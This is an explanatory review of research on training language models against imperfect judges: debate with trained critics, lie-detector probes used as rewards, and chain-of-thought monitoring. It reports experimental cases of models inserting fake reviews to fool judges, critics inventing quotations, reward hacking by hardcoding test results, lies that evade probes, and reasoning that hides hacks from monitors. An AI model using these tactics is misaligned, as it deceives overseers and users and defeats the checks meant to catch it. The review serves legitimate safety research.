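Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a strongly optimised model will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts this. Debate might do so, because a critic trains alongside the solver, the model that answers the question. If the solver finds a trick that fools the judge, the critic can earn reward by exposing it.

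As in the original proposal, developers then keep only the solver's first answer, because they want a model that does the task well. Users don't have to wait for a debate or pay for one.

Safety is another reason to use debate during training and not only afterwards. The judge gets useful information only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and then reward each side for beating the other. Developers could still occasionally run a full debate after deployment to look for bad behaviour, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this would work best with models already trained to debate.

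### An early success with assigned sides

In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan trained models to debate but found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to find one, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to argue about short stories before a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. When they trained the model to persuade the judge without an opponent, accuracy didn't improve.

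The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training. Their skills also carried over to a judge they hadn't trained with. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.51 for models trained without an opponent, which suggests that those models had partly learned the quirks of the judge they trained with.

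Rebuttals seemed to contribute little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading two models argue for opposing answers without seeing each other's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues told each debater which answer to defend, so they couldn't test whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Brown-Cohen and Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. Each debate had four steps:

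1. The model, acting as the solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and judges whether the solver's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward r is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

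The judge did not change during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it. When training the solver with a critic, the team used the correct answers only to measure the results. For comparison, it also trained the solver without a critic, and separately with a reward based on the correct answers.

On problems that the model hadn't trained on, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% with the answer key, so the critic provided about 45% of the improvement that the answer key did. This figure is uncertain because the team trained only one model with the answer key. If that model's real peak were 75.85%, the lower bound of the team's estimate, the figure would be about 66%. The evidence that accuracy peaked higher with the critic than without it is fairly strong, although the team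 overstated its confidence by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell after its peak even though its reward kept rising, but with a critic it levelled off near the peak. This difference matters more than the two-point gain. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method is much more useful if its accuracy stays near the peak.

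To measure how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If the solver learns to write more persuasively, so that the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.95, but the MCC falls to 0.15. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

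Some of this stability may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak, but a run without a critic at the lower learning rate would make the comparison more convincing.

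The team also matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and the solver about 40% of the way through. The team saw no sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about.

### What the solver and the critic learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake reviews into its solutions, written as if they came from the judge or from a critic who had found nothing wrong. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

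In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 is finished before lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The solver assumed that letter 9 always came next and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 might already be finished or might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. The solver then wrote an imaginary review in which the critic "can't find flaws", and predicted an "easy win". The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer.

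When training included a critic, the solver stopped writing fake reviews, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic often correctly pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. In a problem about minimising an expression, for example, it pointed out that the solver had used a value that the variables could never reach, and the judge rejected the solution. But the critic also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes persuaded the judge in a few of its eight verdicts, but rarely in a majority.

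Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it almost never did. The team normally instructed it to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but also tried instructing it to make the strongest case against the solver. The critic ended up behaving the same way under both instructions, because it received more reward for arguing than for agreeing.

### Weaker judges and instructions to deceive

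The team then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The solver exploited this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, whose verdicts were already fairly reliable.

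This is encouraging for scalable oversight, where the judge may be far weaker than the model. However, when the solver couldn't reply, the critic routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge still made better decisions with the reply than without it.

In another test, the team instructed the solver to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, and once wrote that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as it did without it. This happened even without a critic, so the change did not depend on debate, but the judge again remained more reliable when there was a critic.

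The team also instructed the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented errors throughout training, and the judge became less accurate, but the solver still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

These results show that training can override a bad instruction when following it loses reward. They are weaker evidence about a model with harmful aims of its own, which might give correct answers during training for strategic reasons. The team calls the test relatively mild and leaves tests on models with learned misbehaviour to future work.

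Several other changes didn't help:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge picked the better of two attempts, but the solver learned to exploit it even faster.
- **Numbered steps.** The team asked the solver to write short steps that the judge could check in turn. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, possibly because the solver put effort into the format instead of the mathematics. This is a warning about decomposition as well, since a convenient structure doesn't stop a model from learning to fool the judge.
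- **Allowing draws, or using a critic that didn't learn.** In preliminary runs, these versions of debate did no better than having no critic.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic had an advantage because it saw the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver had to prepare for any possible objection. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's responses became much longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long answers. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. The team thinks debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the debaters.

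Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, and the solver's accuracy was similar under each. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and the limit also rules out the long exchanges on which many of the theoretical guarantees depend.

Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues contrast their results with those of another team, which trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. In that team's main experiment, the judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training with debate made the solver more accurate than training without a critic, but less accurate than training with the answer key. The judge got worse during training, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

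The Qwen critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge resisted these tactics for longer but also became more likely to reject correct solutions. Each set-up had only one training run, so the results show what can go wrong but are weak evidence of how often it does.

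The solver could improve while its judge got worse because harsh critiques mostly cause false rejections, which do less harm than false acceptances unless they become extremely common. Suppose harsh critiques reduce the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for right answers and from 30% to 5% for wrong ones. Rad and colleagues' measure J falls from 0.6 to 0.25, but a right answer still receives six times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the solver can keep learning, only more slowly. If the critic wins every time, every solution gets zero reward and the solver learns nothing.

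The DeepMind team attributes part of the difference between the experiments' results to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of its problems before training, so the Qwen team limited the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models. In both sets of experiments, critics learned to exploit judges when the rules allowed it.

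The Qwen team suggested penalising the critic heavily when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. The team didn't know whether such changes would eventually make the rules robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

Fixing the critic may also require a better judge. In a further experiment, DeepMind's team trained only the critic and used the answer key to reward it. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when it was rewarded for its own verdicts, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. Being able to assess a solution wasn't enough to make the critic good at conveying that assessment. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too unresponsive to the critic's arguments.

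### Does the critic need to be trained?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approached this question in 2026 with a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, its researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weaker model scored every combination. Selecting the solution with the best score imitates training the solver, and selecting the critique that lowers the score most imitates training the critic. With enough samples, this procedure finds the solution a that maximises

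min over c of J(a, c)

where J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c. The winner is the solution that does best against its most damaging critique.

The researchers used 28 questions that the solver usually got wrong, covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On programming, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest reduced accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic prevented this drop. A round of rebuttals increased accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

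However, the critiques selected as most damaging were only about as useful as those from a critic that followed a prompt. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, and searching for the strongest critique added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. If this held in real training, developers could get most of the benefit of debate from several ordinary critiques and avoid training an adversary that learns to bluff.

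This seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary finding that an untrained critic was no better than none. The most likely explanation is that Arcadia's method applies much less optimization pressure. It picks the best of at most 20 solutions to one question, whereas a model in training can learn a trick on one question and use it on thousands of others. An untrained critic might catch ordinary mistakes but miss a new trick the solver has learned. Arcadia acknowledges that its method can't detect this sort of learning, and that its small sample could have hidden a modest benefit from stronger critics.

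One of its examples also shows how a debate can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. A program used an incorrect formula for how long a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. For a walk starting at the middle of three points in a row, the formula gave an average of 6 steps. With a weak critique that accepted this figure, the judge thought the program 59% likely to be correct. With a strong critique that gave the answer as 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the critic had found a case where the formula fails but had also miscalculated the answer.

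### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

DeepMind's and Arcadia's debates are much simpler than those in the recent proofs. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, in which one model splits a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters debated reading-comprehension questions, and commercial models checked the final sub-claims.

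Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was usually negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim supposed to be supported, and the estimator gave each one a probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in practice, but their results don't establish that. In the runs with the smallest model, the prover hardly changed from its starting point, so those runs didn't really test whether the incentives would lead it to honesty. The models were also small, the debates shallow, and the rewards noisy. Guan and Hou propose making the final checks reliable, teaching the prover to split claims coherently, and training the estimator separately before it competes with the prover. These steps seem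 sensible. The failure suggests that more complicated protocols will need a lot of preparatory work before anyone can test them properly.

### Why tricks spread more easily than mathematics

DeepMind's team also compared the model's reward on training problems with its reward on problems it hadn't seen. When the reward came from the answer key, the model scored much higher on the training problems, a common sign that it has partly learned those particular problems instead of a general skill. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from an AI judge, with or without a critic.

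This isn't necessarily good news. The team tentatively suggests that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics, so a fake review that works in algebra will also work in geometry. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, the gap widened a lot with the answer key but only slightly with the judge, as this explanation predicts.

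A model could therefore learn tricks from a few exploitable problems and use those tricks everywhere. For the same reason, developers can't rely on held-out problems to reveal reward hacking if the same judge scores them. In the runs without a critic, the reward on unseen problems rose while accuracy on them fell.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Since developers discard the critiques, Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind what the critic writes, as long as the solver's first answer is correct and aligned. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth. Even if the critic lies, they would still consider the debate to be working as intended. The critic's advantage makes the method conservative, because the solver has to write solutions that withstand even unfair attacks.

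They are less comfortable with their critic's behaviour, which included using capital letters and demanding that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They admit that this doesn't inspire confidence, and that the word limits needed to contain it may also suppress real objections. They want to reduce this behaviour in future work.

The Qwen team gave a similar answer but emphasized the danger more. It thought a dishonest critic might be acceptable if only the solver's work mattered, but that the critic's exploitation of the judge might be the team's most important finding. It blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong and never for being honest.

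The defence-attorney argument is reasonable as long as the critic's lies hurt right and wrong answers about equally, or wrong ones more. It fails if some correct answers are especially easy to attack. A solver would then learn to avoid these answers even when they were the best available. For example, a research plan that states its weaknesses might give a dishonest critic more material than a plan that hides them.

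DeepMind's experiment raises another concern because it used the same model as solver and critic. Developers can discard the critiques, but they still deploy a model that was rewarded for bluffing. Nobody has shown that this made the solver less honest, and the prompts told the model which role it was playing. Training two separate models would reduce the risk but use about twice as much memory.

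### What mathematics can show about fuzzy tasks

All the successful experiments in which a model learned to write its own solutions used mathematics, where researchers can count the right answers. Arcadia's researchers argue that if debate training doesn't help on tasks like these, it almost certainly won't help on fuzzy ones. But success on mathematics doesn't imply success on fuzzy tasks, so we may learn more about those tasks from the failures than from the successes. If long or emphatic critiques can sway a judge on a mathematics problem, they will probably also sway it when it assesses a research plan.

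Judging is easier in mathematics because a critic can point to a particular line and the judge can work out whether it is wrong. On a fuzzy task, there may be no such line. Almost any essay or plan is open to some criticism, so the judge has to decide how much each criticism matters. DeepMind's team expects judges to find it substantially harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one on such tasks.

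The mathematics test may have been unusually hard for the judge, though, because it had to assess whether the final answer was right rather than whether the reasoning was sound. A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, so even after an error was found, the judge might have to solve the whole problem itself. A good critic could be more useful on a fuzzy task than it was here if the judge could reject any work with a serious flaw.

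Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose to study fuzzy tasks by training small models with a small judge and evaluating the results with a much stronger judge that the models never train against. This would reveal tricks that fool only the small judge. It could miss errors that both judges share, so researchers would also need human experts to check a sample of the work. Goel and colleagues found that such shared errors are more common among more capable models.

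## Whether a model's internal states can be part of its reward

AI critics and debaters give the judge more text, and a model can learn to make text persuasive. Interpretability could add evidence of what the model represents as true. If a model writes that its program works, but its internal states resemble those it has when it makes false statements, the judge has a reason to doubt the claim, however convincing the text is. Karnofsky hoped that AI watchdogs would use this kind of evidence. But a model rewarded for passing such a check may learn to deceive in ways the check misses.

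### From activations to a reward

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a lie detector, researchers collect truthful and deceptive responses, run them through the model and record the activations. They then fit a probe, which in its simplest form is

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w gives each of them a weight, and b is a constant. Fitting finds the values of w and b that best separate the two kinds of response. The researchers also choose a threshold, and the probe flags responses that score above it. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest responses.

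*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in tests while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But researchers can label a probe's training examples only if they know which answers are true. On questions people can't answer, a probe helps only if the internal signal it learned from those examples still indicates a lie.

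Developers can show a probe's output to a judge or a debater as evidence, or they can use it to score the model directly, for example by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the probe raises an alarm.

In the earlier example of audits, an honest attempt earned 0.2 on average and an undetected fake earned 1. If the probe flags 90% of fakes and 1% of honest attempts, honest attempts earn more on average than fakes once the penalty λ exceeds about 0.9. This is a big improvement on auditing one output in a thousand, which needed a penalty of about 800, because the probe checks every output. But if the model learns to produce fakes that the probe flags only 30% of the time, λ has to exceed about 2.8. If the probe flags fakes no more often than honest attempts, no penalty is large enough.

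Showing a probe's alarms to a judge is similar to using the probe directly as a reward, because when the judge's verdict sets the reward, the model still benefits from avoiding the alarm. Cundy and Gleave make this point about giving human labellers a "deception alarm". The main advantage of using a judge is that it can investigate an alarm and dismiss it if it is false, but this doesn't help with lies that raise no alarm.

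Developers also decide how directly training can optimize against the probe. They can build its score into the training objective, so that the algorithm calculates which changes to the activations would lower the score. Or they can treat the score like any other reward, which gives the algorithm much less information about how to defeat the probe. The following experiments are closer to this second approach.

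### Teaching a model to correct its own claims

Penalising hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact, takes a lot of work because someone has to look up each claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce this work. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

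They first had Gemma write long answers to about 21,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about 5 million checkable claims and searched the web for evidence. It labelled about 23% of them as unsupported. The probes learned from these labels and from Gemini's grades of Gemma's attempts to fix the unsupported claims. The finished system has four steps:

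1. One probe finds the parts of an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. Another estimates how likely each claim is to be a hallucination.
3. If that estimate is high enough, the model reconsiders the claim and chooses to keep it, correct it or retract it.
4. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic.

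In one answer, for example, the model called Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion and then corrected this to seven titles. Before training, Gemma succeeded in only about 15% of its attempts to correct an unsupported claim. It succeeded in 69% of its attempts at retraction, which only requires identifying the doubtful claim.

With the whole system running, hallucinations fell by 58%. Out of every 100 that the original model would have produced, the trained model avoided about 10 without help. Inserting corrections while it was still writing prevented about 35 more, partly because later claims no longer built on the mistake. The corrections and retractions themselves resolved about 13. With the same monitoring but no training, the original Gemma's hallucinations fell by about 31%.

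Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes after deployment. The 10% is the best measure of how much the reward changed the model's ordinary answers, and it was a side effect, because training rewarded how the model handled flagged claims, not its first drafts. The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer after training as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks were also similar.

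The cost saving is more impressive. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. These numbers are approximate, since *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's announcement of the work, gives about $2,500 for the full run of roughly 360 steps. They also exclude the cost of labelling the claims used to train the probes. Even so, making each reward about 90 times cheaper supports the case for moderate investment, as long as the probe stays accurate.

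Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which read the text written by the model in training. This was to stop the model from raising its reward by changing its own activations. Goodfire later ran the same probes on the trained model's activations and used them to choose the best of 32 attempted fixes. The success rates were almost the same as with the frozen copy. Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations.

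However, the frozen copy shows how the original model represents a text, which may differ from how the trained model represents it. The copy is in effect an AI judge whose opinion developers read from its activations instead of its words. This can be worthwhile, because Gemma's probes picked good corrections much more reliably than Gemma's own ratings did. But the copy can't reveal knowledge or intentions that the model acquired during training, and these matter most when the model becomes more capable than its judges.

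Hallucination is also an easy test, because a model that misremembers a date isn't concealing anything. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so errors it makes consistently could go undetected, although the team checked samples by hand. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimisation might teach the model to evade the probes.

### When a lie detector produces honesty

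Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, studied a case in which lying is rewarded. They built a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one conversation, a company's finance chief asks an AI-powered app whether anything unusual has happened. The app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The app admits this in the truthful response and denies it in the deceptive one.

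One assumption of the experiment is that cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them. A probe trained on 5% of the examples flags suspicious responses for review by a more expensive labeller who can recognise lies. The simulated labellers give an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. These scores determine how often they prefer each response, and a reward model learns from their choices.

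If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a random lie earns an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, so training should favour honesty whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. But models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their responses when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. At a detection rate of 70%, a random lie would earn −0.1 on average, but the models had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed, so its errors were again exploitable rather than random.

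Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **A more accurate detector.** When the detector caught 95% of lies, a model trained with GRPO lied in only 8% of its responses.
- **A stronger drift penalty.** The starting model was mostly honest, so keeping the trained model close to it helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero.
- **Less exploration.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of response pairs, so the model can't try out its own lies and see which ones succeed. At realistic detection rates, it kept lying below 25%.

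Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches over 90% of lies, along with further monitoring that isn't used in training. Some of their advice conflicts with normal practice. Methods that let a model explore usually produce better models than DPO, and many developers have weakened or dropped the drift penalty when they train models to reason. The experiments used small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and lies that directly contradicted information in the conversation. Detectors were more accurate on larger models, but Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

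FAR.AI followed this with a more realistic test, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Models trained on coding tasks learned to hack the reward by writing the expected test results into their programs, although no one directly rewarded harmful output. The researchers then added a penalty from a deception probe and found three outcomes. The model stayed honest, deceived while its activations no longer triggered the probe, or deceived with text that didn't trigger the probe.

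The activations changed during reinforcement learning with or without the penalty. The penalty itself encouraged only deceptive text that evaded the probe. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect this from algorithms in the same family as GRPO, because, roughly, they don't calculate how to alter the activations behind a given response.

When both the probe's penalty and the drift penalty were strong enough, training could produce honest models. According to the abstract on ICML's site, these settings do so "reliably", which is a stronger claim. Either way, the results suggest that training against a deception probe can make a model honest under the right conditions, but developers can't assume a model is honest just because the probe has stopped flagging deception.

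They also complicate the case for keeping probes out of training. If ordinary reinforcement learning can change a model's activations enough that a probe stops working, developers who use the probe only for monitoring still have to test it regularly and sometimes fit a new one.

### Chains of thought

Developers have more experience with a related kind of evidence, the chain of thought in which many models write out their reasoning before answering. People can read it directly, unlike activations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends using this monitoring alongside other safety methods but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile.

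As a rule, OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning itself. Pachocki explains that if training rewards only the results, it creates no direct incentive to keep a misaligned aim out of the chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable.

Experiments support the rule. In a 2025 OpenAI study summarised by Cundy and Gleave, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised chains of thought that revealed a plan to hack the reward. The chains of thought changed so that they no longer triggered the monitor.

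Google found something similar in a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. During training on the chains of thought, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks not mentioned in the chain of thought rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reward couldn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

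Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring. OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* in March 2026. By September, Pachocki reported that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any of it down.

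OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the decline to ordinary progress. Better text prediction and certain architectural changes let models do more without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give them more control over what the chain contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

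Developers might be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the answer that follows. They measure this by mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the model's output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought C. The method needs no monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for evading one. It made chains of thought easier to monitor in three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. A chain of thought could still predict an answer well without revealing the motive behind it, so these results are better evidence that the method restores lost information than that it exposes a hidden aim.

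### Whether training on a probe destroys it

Some safety researchers call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" because they want to keep these tools as a test that the model has never trained on. If developers train only on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought, and if that becomes unreliable, they can check the activations. If they also train on the activations and the tools stop detecting dishonesty, the model may have become honest or may just have become harder to read, and developers have lost their best way to find out which.

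*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by an interpretability researcher, defends studying the technique but doesn't claim that companies should already use it on their most advanced models. The researcher argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that whether internal states make a worse proxy than outputs is an empirical question. Internal states may be the easiest way to specify some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, or behaving well for reasons other than being watched. The researcher also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final test, and doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

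The researcher's main technical argument is that training tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. This fits both sets of results fairly well. Gemma could earn more reward by getting better at correcting mistakes, so training put little pressure on it to evade the probes. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth, and evasion was common unless the detector was very accurate or something else held the model back.

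How often developers retrain the probe may also matter. If the probe stays frozen, training pushes against one fixed measurement, and researchers can probably fit a new probe to the finished model. If developers refit it every 100 steps, each new probe finds the signal wherever it has moved, and training then pushes against that probe too. The researcher thinks refitting would probably make the reward more effective but might eventually produce a model that no simple probe can read. A commenter replied that if a model's representations have shifted in a readable way, they may keep doing so. Neither cited an experiment comparing frozen and refitted probes. Goodfire froze both its probes and the copy of the model they read, so its good result provides little evidence about refitted probes.

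Another commenter suspected that using a probe's score as a reward could do wider damage than building it into the training objective, because the model would learn to fool other probes as well as the one it trained against. *The Obfuscation Atlas* offers some indirect support. If the penalty mostly changes what a model writes, a second probe that reads the same text may miss the same lies, even if developers never used it in training. Keeping a probe in reserve is therefore not enough unless someone has tested it on models known to deceive.

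Losing these tools would be harmful because companies already depend on them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own AI agents and uses activation probes as its first layer. Pachocki hopes that combining probes with chain-of-thought monitoring will make up for some of what chain-of-thought monitoring has lost.

The two sides also disagree about how soon companies might start. The researcher who wrote the post thinks that adding probes to the training of leading models would be too much trouble unless the gains were large. A commenter thought the engineering would take a few days at most. If the commenter is right, the effort involved won't stop companies from using probes as rewards, and a critic in the same discussion fears that they will do so unless someone has already shown that a particular method leads to concealment.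 Testing whether a method leads to concealment would take more work than adding the probes, because it requires accurate detectors, models known to deceive, and monitoring tools that developers keep out of training even when using them would raise the model's scores.

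## Whether an accurate reward produces the intended goals

Even if one of these methods worked so well that the judge never rewarded a bad answer, the model could still learn goals that its developers didn't intend.

### Two models with the same score

Two equally skilled coding models could have different goals, one to help its users and the other to get approval from whoever assesses its work. Suppose both train on the same 1,000 tasks, 50 of which are impossible. Both would write good code on the other 950, because good code helps users and also earns approval. On the impossible tasks, both would report failure, because this evaluator detects and penalises every faked result. Their outputs and rewards would be identical, so training would not favour either model.

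Each model then does 100,000 tasks for customers. Again 5% are impossible, and in a tenth of those cases nobody would notice a fake result. If the second model can tell which cases these are, it fakes 500, while the first model fakes none.

The perfect evaluator still helped, because a worse one would have rewarded the second model more than the first. But it only gave the two models equal reward, as Cotra described.

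In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much real models seek reward. They trained two copies of a model on made-up documents. In the first copy's documents, automatic graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy then uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 40 percentage points. A model that followed its developers' preferences instead would have a negative gap.

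They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. Whether the model kept a promise to its supervisor also came to depend much more on what it believed graders rewarded.

This supports Cotra's concern, but it doesn't show what a perfectly accurate reward would have done. In another test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Errors in the reward may therefore widen this gap, and if so, removing them would improve models' goals as well as reduce cheating.

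### What breaks the tie

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) treat a model as a mixture of policies, each weighted by how often the model follows it. They prove that in an idealised form of training, policies that earn less than the top reward gradually disappear. Among policies that tie for the top reward, whichever started with more weight keeps extending its lead.

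For example, suppose a model starts by following a helpful policy 30% of the time, an approval-seeking one 20% and an incompetent one 50%. The first two always earn a reward of 1 and the third always earns 0. When the incompetent policy's share has fallen to 1%, their equations give the helpful policy about 82% and the approval-seeking one about 17%. If the helpful and approval-seeking policies had swapped starting shares, the approval-seeking one would have finished with about 82%.

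This is close to what Karnofsky hopes for, as long as honesty starts ahead. The theorem unrealistically assumes that the policies themselves don't change during training, but it shows why the model's starting point could matter so much.

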